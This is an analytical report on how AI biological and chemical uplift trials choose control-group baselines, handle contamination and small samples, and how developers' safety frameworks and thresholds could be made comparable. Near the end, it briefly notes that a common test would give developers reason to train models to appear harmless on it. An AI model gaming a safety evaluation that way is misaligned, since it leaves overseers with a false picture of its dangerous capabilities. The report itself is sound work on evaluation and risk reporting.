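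Anthropic has run several smaller trials of its own. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported the results in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a release. In April 2026, it described a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which PhD biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. In June, it reported an exercise about novel chemical agents in which seven PhD chemists had access to Claude Mythos 5 and three did not.

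| Trial | Participants | What the control group could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | 153 novices | Internet, with all known AI tools blocked | 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 novices | Internet search without AI summaries | Over 17% accuracy with AI and about 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63–6.87) |
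| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, written plan | 8–10 people per group | Basic internet resources | Average score of 63% ± 13 with AI and 25% ± 13 without; ratio 2.53 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, written protocol | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Internet only | Average of 4.3 critical errors out of 18 with the model; protocols significantly better than the control group's |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, chemistry exercise | 7 chemists with the model, 3 without | Internet only | "Significant uplift", with no figure |

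### Today's internet and the named baselines

Unlike Hong's and Zhang's teams, Anthropic has its own safety framework, but the control group in its Mythos Preview trial did not match its stated baseline. Anthropic wrote that it measures uplift relative to "tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable". The control group could use the internet as it was in 2026, but no AI models.

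This mismatch causes two errors in opposite directions. People in 2023 could use GPT-4, so a control group without any chatbot is too weak. The internet of 2026 has three more years of papers, videos and AI-written pages, which makes the control group too strong. The net error is

measured difference − intended difference = P(success in named baseline) − P(success in control group)

Suppose a novice has a 12% chance of success with a new model and had a 4% chance with the tools of 2023, so the uplift ratio the trial is meant to measure is 3. If today's internet-only group succeeds 5% of the time, the trial will give a ratio of 2.4. If lacking chatbots hurts the group more than newer web pages help it, and it succeeds only 3% of the time, the trial will give a ratio of 4. Without measuring the 2023 baseline separately, nobody can tell whether the trial overstates or understates the uplift.

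Giving a third group of participants a model from 2023 could largely solve this problem. Anthropic presumably still has the weights of its models from that year. In the Mythos Preview trial, it gave ten people Claude Opus 4.6, its model from earlier in the year. They averaged 6.6 critical errors, compared with 4.3 for participants using the newer model. This comparison measured the improvement over a recent model, which is a post-AI baseline, but the same design would work with a 2023 model.

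An article by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team justified using the internet as the baseline in the company's earlier trials by calling it the "most easily accessible alternative" to AI. That was reasonable when few people used chatbots. By 2025, a free chatbot was about as easy to reach as a search engine, so the same reasoning now supports giving the control group AI as well. Although public chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, some open-weight models refuse very few, so ease of access is a poor justification for excluding AI. A pre-AI baseline needs a different justification, such as the cumulative effect of many small increases.

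A control group without AI roughly matches OpenAI's 2021 baseline, so researchers using it don't have to decide which chatbots to include. However, people who work without AI in 2025 or 2026 may not resemble people who worked in 2021.

### Traces of AI in the control group

AI can reach a control group in several ways, and some are easier to block than others.

Hong and colleagues blocked AI companies' websites, and blocked AI-written answers in search results both on participants' devices and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post questions. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants to use a search tab that leaves out AI summaries. Anthropic describes its control groups only as having the internet or "basic internet resources", and doesn't specify whether their search results included AI answers.

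Some participants may also break the rules. In Hong's trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said that they had occasionally used AI for help. If a share *c* of the control group in effect has the model, then

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

Even if all four had used AI throughout, the trial would have underestimated the true difference by only about 5%. They reported using it in no more than a quarter of sessions, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. However, these reports are only as reliable as the people making them are honest. Zhang's team could not rule out secret use either, but most of the people doing the written tasks were paid hourly with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

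No filter reliably removes AI-written web pages, so a control participant who reads a clear explanation of a laboratory technique online may be getting a chatbot's help indirectly.

Researchers also cannot remove what people have already learned. Most of Hong's participants were undergraduates in the Boston area in 2025, and many had probably used chatbots in their studies. The team gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning the groups. The training included no examples from the study, so it probably did little for the control group's laboratory skills, but it may have made the AI group better at using the models than typical novices.

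How much this contamination matters depends on the task. For practical laboratory work, an internet-only group is probably a fair substitute for people in 2021. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and YouTube already had many laboratory demonstrations in 2021. In Zhang's trial, the control group was right only about 5% of the time, so contamination can't have raised its score by more than about 5 percentage points. But even a small increase can greatly change the ratio between the two groups' scores. If the same people would have scored 2.5% in 2021, the measured ratio is about half of what it should be.

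One of Zhang's tests illustrates how much a single resource can change the baseline. For a long virology problem, the team gave participants the published paper describing the relevant method. The control group averaged 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, making this the only one of eight task sets on which AI did not help. The team argues that the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. This evidence is only suggestive, because the instructions accidentally left out a required section and the models refused some requests.

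### Saving old results

Researchers could avoid some of the contamination by reusing an earlier control group's results. Developers already reuse expert scores on written tests. The nonprofit SecureBio found that experts averaged 22.1% on its Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic used this figure as a threshold in May 2025. Anthropic was still using it in September 2026, when Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The experts took the test without AI, and later improvements in chatbots cannot change their scores.

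Anthropic also has a record of this kind for novices. In the summer of 2024, it collected answers to 33 questions about biological weapons from people with general science degrees, degrees in relevant fields, or relevant doctorates. It used the results to judge later models, including Opus 4, which beat the experts on 17 questions. That was below the threshold of more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27.

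The method has limits. A test has to stay secret, or people and models will find the answers; some of Zhang's participants found questions from two public tests online. Graders also have to apply the same standards years later, and Anthropic considered the grading of its 33 questions unreliable even over a much shorter period. Finally, a saved result covers only the task people did at the time, so nobody can use it to work out how the same novices would have done in a laboratory.

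### When few people succeed

In Hong's trial, the small number of successes limited the precision more than the number of participants did. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, so the ratio between them was based on only nine successes. The table shows how that ratio would change if a few more or fewer people in the control group had succeeded and the AI group's result had stayed the same.

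| Successes in the control group, out of 76 | Success rate | Uplift ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Undefined | +5.2 points |
| 1 | 1.3% | 3.9 | +3.9 points |
| 3 | 3.9% | 1.3 | +1.2 points |
| 5 (actual result) | 6.6% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| 7 | 9.2% | 0.56 | −4.0 points |

With two fewer successes in the control group, the model would have appeared to help people rather than hinder them. With four fewer, it would have appeared to quadruple their chances of success. The difference in percentage points changes much less, which is a good reason to report it alongside the ratio.

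A rough formula shows why. When success is rare, the 95% interval for a ratio runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes in the two groups and

k ≈ e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With 4 and 5 successes, *k* is about 3.7, which gives an interval close to the one Hong's team calculated by a more exact method. *k* would fall to about 1.5 with 40 and 50 successes, but getting that many at the same success rates would take about 1,530 participants working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

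Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that mid-2025 models gave no help. It is stronger evidence against very large effects, since the upper end of the interval is 2.62.

Anthropic's trials avoid the problem of rare successes by grading plans on a scale, so every participant gets a score. But ratios of average scores are also unstable when the control group is small. For Opus 4, the control group averaged 25%, give or take 13 points. If its true average was 12%, the ratio would be 5.3 instead of 2.53, and if it was 38%, the ratio would be 1.7. The AI group's margin of error widens the range.

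The chemistry exercise had three people in its control group. If the model made no difference, the chance that all three would finish behind the other seven participants would be 1 in 120, so a trial this small can detect a very large effect. It cannot measure the size of that effect with any precision, because one unusually good or bad chemist would make up a third of the control group.

The type of ratio also matters. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is an odds ratio. A group's odds are its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

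odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here *p₁* is the success rate with AI and *p₀* is the rate without it. The uplift ratio, *p₁*/*p₀*, is roughly 3.5. The gap between the uplift ratio and the odds ratio grows as success becomes more common. For example, an increase from 50% to 80% gives an uplift ratio of 1.6 but an odds ratio of 4.

### Tasks that stand in for an attack

The first two trials in the table had different results, apparently more because their tasks differed than because their control groups did. Novices with AI did far better than the control group on written and coding problems in one trial, but little better, if at all, in the laboratory in the other. Both control groups could use the internet but not AI, and the AI groups used many of the same models.

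One explanation is that written tests leave out manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was based on the premise that lack of skill is often a bigger barrier for untrained people than lack of knowledge. It also compared using a reasoning model with using the internet alone. Hong's team found that AI models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and novices were poorly equipped to notice these errors.

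Another explanation is that people do not get the most out of a model. In Zhang's trial, the best model alone usually outscored novices using AI. In Hong's, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although they could have asked a model to look at their work. A better-trained or more determined attacker might get more help than these participants did.

Even Hong's laboratory tasks were easier than a real attack in some respects, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one process. Anthropic's written protocols are further removed from an attack, and Anthropic warns that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out. Trials like these can show that a model removes one obstacle, but they do not measure how much it would help someone carry out an attack.

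### Models that arrive before the results

Developers release models faster than researchers can run large trials. Hong's team gave the AI group GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended, so the trial tested a changing set of models. Zhang's team added Claude Opus 4 halfway through; only 11% of participants used it, and the team found no significant effect on the results.

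Both papers appeared in February 2026, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. A small benefit in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. Anthropic's shorter trials are less out of date, but they still took longer than automated tests. Anthropic therefore ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and used the automated tests to check that the released version had similar abilities.

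Conditions can also change between a company's own trials. People using Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 critical errors, while those using the newer Opus 4.6 made 6.6. It would be surprising if the newer model were less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, but the Opus 4.6 group had only three, and each group had only ten people. Each trial also had its own control group, one with 11 people and the other with 6. Comparing each model with its own control group would remove some of this noise.

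### Decisions without a control group

A trial with a control group does not necessarily settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the Mythos Preview protocol trial, Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18, whatever the control group scored. In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and Anthropic described no control group. A notable result would have required a plan that was both credible and distinguishable from those made with earlier models. Anthropic stated a 2023 baseline, used an internet-only control group in one trial, and included a comparison with earlier models in the other.

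Some models get no uplift trial. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it may skip these trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic found it hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but treated the model as if it had, as it had done with less capable models. OpenAI has taken similar precautions. An exact uplift figure matters less when a developer is already applying the stronger safeguards.

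Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, so more depended on the evidence. Experts tested the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4, with 0 meaning it added nothing useful to textbooks or a simple web search. The baseline was each expert's idea of what such a search would find. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

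Anthropic also held exercises in June and September in which biologists worked with AI experts on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. The exercises compared general biologists with specialists to see whether the model could make up for missing expertise, but every team had the model. In June, with Mythos 5, two of the three general teams beat all three specialist teams. In September, with Mythos 5.1, the specialists were slightly ahead. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so the reversal may well be due to chance.

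Anthropic asked people to estimate the counterfactual instead of using a control group. For the June exercise, graders' estimates of how long the plans would have taken without AI tools ranged from 40 to 95 working days. The teams finished in 16 hours, a speed-up of 20 to 48 times if a working day is eight hours. In September, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

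Such estimates are useful when a control group is impractical, for example because too few world-leading specialists are available for a randomised trial. But Hong's results give reason for caution, because they suggest that people are poor judges of a counterfactual they have not experienced. Experts and forecasters expected AI to more than double novices' success rate, and it did not. During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

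Automated tests are quicker than uplift trials, but they measure what a model knows rather than how much it adds to what people can do without it. They also stop being informative once models pass them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, urged Anthropic to develop new evaluations with outside groups, expand evaluations that involve people, and conduct independent risk assessments.

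Anthropic continued to rely on estimates in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but asked how high the number would need to have been to change the decision. A larger trial would give a more reliable number but would not answer that question.

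## Whether results under different baselines can be compared

Two developers can each run a careful trial and still publish figures that rank their models in the wrong order. Suppose both measure how often novices complete the same dangerous laboratory task, but Developer A's control group can use only internet search, while Developer B's can also use the AI models already on the market.

| Developer | Success with the new model | Success in the control group | Control group's tools | Reported uplift |
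|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | Internet search | 5× |
| B | 8% | 6.4% | Internet search and existing AI models | 1.25× |

B's model is more dangerous, because 8 of every 100 novices succeed with it and only 5 succeed with A's. But someone who saw only the ratios would think that A's model was a serious concern and B's was almost harmless. Reporting percentage points wouldn't help, since A would report an increase of 4 points and B only 1.6.

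The order is wrong only because the developers used different baselines. If both used internet search, A would report 5× and B would report 8×. If both used existing models, A would report 0.78× and B 1.25×. B's figure is higher either way, because dividing two numbers by the same baseline cannot change which is larger. For ranking models, using the same baseline therefore matters more than which baseline is used. The choice does matter for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A's model makes novices five times as likely to succeed as search does, but a model they can already get would help them even more.

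Let *a* and *b* be the success rates with A's and B's models, *s* the rate with search and *e* the rate with search and existing models. The reported ratios hide the fact that B's model is more dangerous whenever

1 < b/a < e/s

In the example, *e*/*s* is 6.4, so B could report the lower ratio even if novices were up to 6.4 times as likely to succeed with B's model as with A's. That covers any success rate for B's model between 5% and 32%. The upper limit would be 10% if existing models only doubled the success rate with search, so mixing baselines becomes more misleading as public models improve.

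### B's model under three other tests

B also can't use the trial result alone to apply the other comparisons that companies and lawmakers have used, because each one requires different facts.

| Test | What B still has to find out | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2025 uniqueness test | How narrowly to define the threat scenario; whether attackers can really get the existing models; whether safeguards can reduce the risk | Not uniquely enabling |
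| EU Code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models | Which existing model to use as the reference; whether that model's risks are acceptable; how both models score on relevant benchmarks | Probably not similarly safe |
| California's SB 53 | How many people one success could harm; how likely an attack is; whether the model's help is expert-level; whether the same information is public | Depends mostly on the size of the harm |

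Under the uniqueness test, the attack could happen without B's model because 6.4% of novices already succeed. B could reach the opposite result only by defining the scenario very narrowly, for example as an attack method that works at least 7% of the time. Under Meta's 2026 wording, B's model could still count as a material factor.

For the EU test, B would first have to work out which models produced the 6.4%. Novices in the control group may have switched between several models, whereas the Code requires a comparison with one safe reference model. If another company made that model, B would need the model's weights and enough other information to assess it fully. The Code's comparison uses benchmark scores rather than trial results, but B could hardly ignore its own trial, in which a quarter more novices succeeded with the new model. If its model failed the test, B would have to do the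 full assessment.

Under SB 53, B gets no credit for the existing models, because information from a foundation model does not count as public. The size of the harm matters more, because if a successful attempt could injure at most ten people and do little damage to property, the risk would fall outside the law's definition at any success rate. If it could kill hundreds, B would have to judge whether the risk was "material". B's model could therefore be neither unique nor similarly safe and still pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

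### Converting one ratio into another

Readers can sometimes put A's and B's results on the same baseline, because ratios chain:

uplift over search = uplift over existing models × existing models' uplift over search

b/s = (b/e) × (e/s)

For B's model, this gives 1.25 × 6.4 = 8. Differences can also be combined, by adding them. The new model adds 1.6 points over existing models, which add 5.4 points over search, for a total of 7 points.

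Comparing the results is difficult because neither developer reported the middle term, 6.4. Someone has to measure how much existing models help compared with search, and this is often not done. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

The middle term must also match B's trial in several ways:

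- The task. Existing models might help a great deal with planning an experiment and very little with carrying it out.
- The people. Suppose biologists with doctorates succeed 20% of the time with search and 30% with existing models. Their middle term is 1.5, which would turn B's 1.25× into 1.9× instead of 8×.
- The elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities. If the existing models refused dangerous requests in one trial and complied in the other, the two trials in effect used different models.
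- The outcome. A ratio of scores for written plans cannot be multiplied by a ratio of success rates in a laboratory.
- The date. "Existing models" in January are not the same as those in October.

Even when everything matches, the errors in the two ratios combine. Suppose each ratio has a 95% interval that runs from half its value to double it. If the ratios come from independent trials, the interval around the converted figure of 8× runs from about 3× to 21×. B could avoid most of this problem by adding a third group that uses only search to its own trial and comparing the new model with search directly.

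Other baselines fit into the chain less well. Williams and colleagues list human performance as one possible baseline, and developers often compare a model's test score with that of experts. The model and the experts work separately in these tests, so the results do not show how much the model's help would improve anyone's chances.

Readers can combine results that compare each of a company's models with the one before. If a developer reported that each of its last three models was 1.5 times as helpful as its predecessor, readers could multiply the ratios and find that the newest was about 3.4 times as helpful as the model before all three. They could not do this if the developer had skipped one comparison or changed the task partway through.

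The simplest solution is for developers to publish the underlying success rates. If readers know that novices succeed 5% of the time with A's model and 8% with B's on the same task, they can compare the two without converting anything. Success rates also show how much a ratio matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the same percentage increase matters far more for heart attacks, which kill many people, than for shark attacks, which kill few. B's ratio of 1.25 means 16 more successes per 1,000 attempts if the baseline is 6.4%, but only one more per 4,000 attempts if the baseline is 0.1%.

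### Why pass-or-fail ratings do not convert

Developers often publish a rating, such as "High", instead of a ratio. Suppose developer A rates a model High if its uplift over search is at least 3×, and developer B rates a model High if its uplift over existing models is at least 2×. A's model is rated High and B's is not.

An outsider who knew both cutoffs and the middle term could work out that the uplift over search was at least 3× for A's model and less than 2 × 6.4 = 12.8× for B's. Because these ranges overlap, the outsider still couldn't tell which model was more dangerous. The information needed for a conversion can't be recovered from the ratings.

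Real ratings are usually even less informative, because most thresholds use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" rather than numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that safety frameworks also differ in how they define thresholds, how often models are tested, and how much buffer they leave between evaluation results and thresholds. A developer that leaves a larger buffer might therefore rate a model High when another would not, even if both had the same test results.

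A High rating may not mean that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all treated models as if they had crossed a threshold because the companies could not rule it out. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but the rating then partly reflects how much the developer knows, and better evidence could lower it without any change in the model.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear whether the levels within a framework are comparable. A company's top level for biological weapons might represent a much greater risk than its top level for automated research, or a much smaller one. By contrast, the aviation industry limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight to fewer than one per billion flight hours. That limit has a number and a unit, so regulators can compare aircraft from different manufacturers.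 AI developers would struggle to copy it now because they have no long record of failures from which to estimate failure rates.

### What comparisons of frameworks have found

In its December 2025 survey of twelve frameworks, METR identified nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and accountability, but a baseline was not among them. The biological weapons thresholds that METR quoted also differ in the people they cover and the outcome they describe.

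| Developer | Who gets help | What the threshold describes | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
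| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience in biology | Developing a biological weapon | None |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert | Making a viable pandemic agent | None |
| xAI | Not specified | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | None |

Some of these developers have since updated their frameworks. Even if all six had used the same baseline in 2025, readers could not have converted one threshold into another, because creating a threat and reliably deploying a weapon are different outcomes. xAI's is the only threshold in the table with a numerical cutoff, but it measures refusals instead of uplift. A model that almost always refused to explain how to make a weapon would meet xAI's limit whether or not it knew how.

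SaferAI, the nonprofit that also tested GLM-5.2, has graded the same twelve developers' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how companies identify risks, how they analyse them, how they reduce them and who is responsible. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0% to 100%, and two others checked them for consistency.

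Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores. The table shows the results on the criteria most relevant to baselines.

| Criterion | Best score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
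| Acceptable risk has a numerical severity and probability | 0% | All 0% |
| Acceptable risk at least has a probability | 10% (OpenAI, Meta and Magic) | All 0% |
| Capability thresholds have numbers | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic) | Eight at 10% or lower |
| The developer tracks changes in outside risks | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Meta 25%, ten at 10% or lower |
| The developer justifies its safeguards by the remaining risk, without relying on other companies' standards | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Five at 25%, six at 10% or lower |

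The fourth criterion matters for any developer that uses a post-AI baseline, because the developer can't know its baseline without tracking what others have released. But this criterion accounts for only about 0.5% of the total score. None of the 65 criteria is specifically about whether a framework names its baseline, so a developer could get a high grade and still publish results that nobody could compare with other developers' results.

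Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for several changes to its framework, including a vaguer baseline. Version 2.0 had a threshold for AI progress substantially faster than "2020–2024 rates", with a doubling as an example. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates". Anthropic later removed a similar range of years from its threshold. Removing the years may make a threshold easier to apply as conditions change, but it also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check.

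The scores are based on what companies wrote, so they don't show whether companies did what they said. They also measure whether a process exists, without testing whether it works. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its framework, the version that was scored. Graders can also disagree widely. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%, partly because it looked at safety practices beyond the frameworks. Such scorecards are no easier to combine than uplift figures from different baselines.

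### Proposals for common reporting

The least demanding proposal is for every developer to name its baseline, which would take almost no effort. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to define what they mean by risk and, if they mean marginal risk, to specify the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar recommendation. If A and B had named their baselines, readers would have known not to compare 5× with 1.25×, but they still could not have converted one figure into the other without the middle term.

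A second proposal is to report results against two baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends comparing a new model both with other available models and with performance without AI, measured in trials. One reason is that companies can withdraw closed models. If the models in B's baseline were closed and their developers withdrew them, the baseline could fall from 6.4% back towards 1%, and B's reported 1.25× would greatly understate what its model added.

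Reporting against two baselines would make trials more expensive or less precise. A developer with 150 volunteers could split them into two groups of 75 or three groups of 50. With three groups, the margin of error for each comparison would be about 22% wider. That loss of precision seems acceptable in exchange for learning how the two baselines differ, although some trials are already so small that they can detect only very large effects.

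Developers could also publish results for the same reference model. Suppose A and B each gave an extra group of novices the same open-weight model, and 2.5% of that group succeeded in each trial. A's model would have an uplift of 2× over the reference and B's would have an uplift of 3.2×. If B's volunteers were slightly more skilled than A's, or its graders slightly stricter, the difference would affect both of B's groups and partly cancel out. Open-weight models are especially suitable as references because anyone can keep a copy and run it again years later.

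Meta already promises to publish results for comparable models, but it did not name the open-weight models in its Muse Spark report, so other developers cannot repeat the comparison. A reference model would become less useful over time. Testers might learn to get better results from it, and a task that was once hard might become so easy for new models that it no longer distinguishes between them.

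The safety standard for medical devices is a useful precedent. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can use an existing risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the devices could lead to hazards. They found it unclear whether AI developers do the same when they rely on similar models.

The most ambitious proposal is for the whole industry to agree on common baselines. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares two approaches. Static historical standards are consistent and give clear benchmarks, but they could put careful developers at a disadvantage and ignore changes in the world that are unrelated to AI. Marginal risk assessments can respond to such changes, but they may allow "risk creep" as small increases compound. The Forum described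 the choice as an open question that would benefit from "harmonized practices".

The baselines used by the Forum's own members differed widely. In June 2025, the Forum described Anthropic as using a fixed 2023 baseline to assess models before safeguards, but considering competitors' conduct when deciding which safeguards to require. It described Meta as comparing outcomes with existing tools "including other frontier models", whereas Meta's 2026 wording excludes general-purpose AI from that comparison.

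The Forum suggested that developers could promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. Sharing this information would be valuable because companies currently know little about each other's safeguards. The promise would be weaker, because it would stop a company from falling behind the rest of the industry but wouldn't stop the whole industry from having poor safeguards. It also wouldn't make uplift results comparable, since it covers what developers do about risk, not how they measure it.

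*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes comparing every open-weight release with the best closed models. Releases that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. Those about as capable would go through standard evaluations, and those far behind would get lighter treatment. This is easy to apply, but the baseline moves as closed models improve, so an open-weight model that needed an audit in one year could qualify for light treatment a few years later without becoming any less dangerous.

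*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a paper led by researchers at Oxford, treats comparability as an unsolved problem. The problem is how to describe risk so that descriptions remain comparable between developers and also show when total risk is growing. The paper assigns this problem to developers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. It classifies the problem as a shortcoming in implementation rather than a lack of scientific consensus, which suggests that developers could make progress without waiting for new research.

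The control groups in the main uplift trials since 2025 all had the internet but no AI models, so developers already share a baseline in one respect. They could make it an explicit standard by agreeing on details such as whether to block AI-written search summaries and whether participants may ask questions on forums. They could then add a group with access to existing models when they need to measure the effect of a particular release.

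### The case against a common baseline

Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes a framework can have, helping a company learn how to manage risk and letting outsiders hold it to account. They judged current frameworks better suited to the first. A company deciding whether its next model needs stronger filters may learn most from comparing that model with its last one, using the same testers and tasks. It gains little from producing results in a competitor's format, and might have to drop a more informative test to do so.

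Agreeing on a common test too early could also commit developers to a bad measure. The first large trials, in 2024, graded written answers and plans. If developers had made those tests the industry standard, their results would now be easy to compare but would be poor evidence of manual skill. A common test would also give developers a reason to train their models to do well on it, or to appear harmless.

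*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns about "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Numbers are easy to compare and add up, but they can hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A summary table might report a range of 3× to 21× as "8×", and readers might then rank B's model above one that scored 7×.

These are good reasons not to settle on one test, but weaker reasons not to disclose baselines and success rates. A developer that publishes both can still change its tasks every year. If it runs the same reference model on the old and new tasks, readers can see how much of a change in scores comes from the tasks. When statistical agencies update the goods in a price index, they similarly calculate the old and new versions for the same period and link them.

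The argument that frameworks are mainly for internal use is also weaker now that California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework and the EU uses frameworks to supervise providers. Regulators have to compare companies even if the companies don't need those comparisons themselves.

A more serious objection is that attackers could use the comparisons too. If every developer published success rates for the same dangerous task, attackers could look up which model helps most. Developers could instead give the exact figures to regulators, as signatories of the EU Code already do with confidential Model Reports, and publish only the baseline, the type of task and a broad range for the result.
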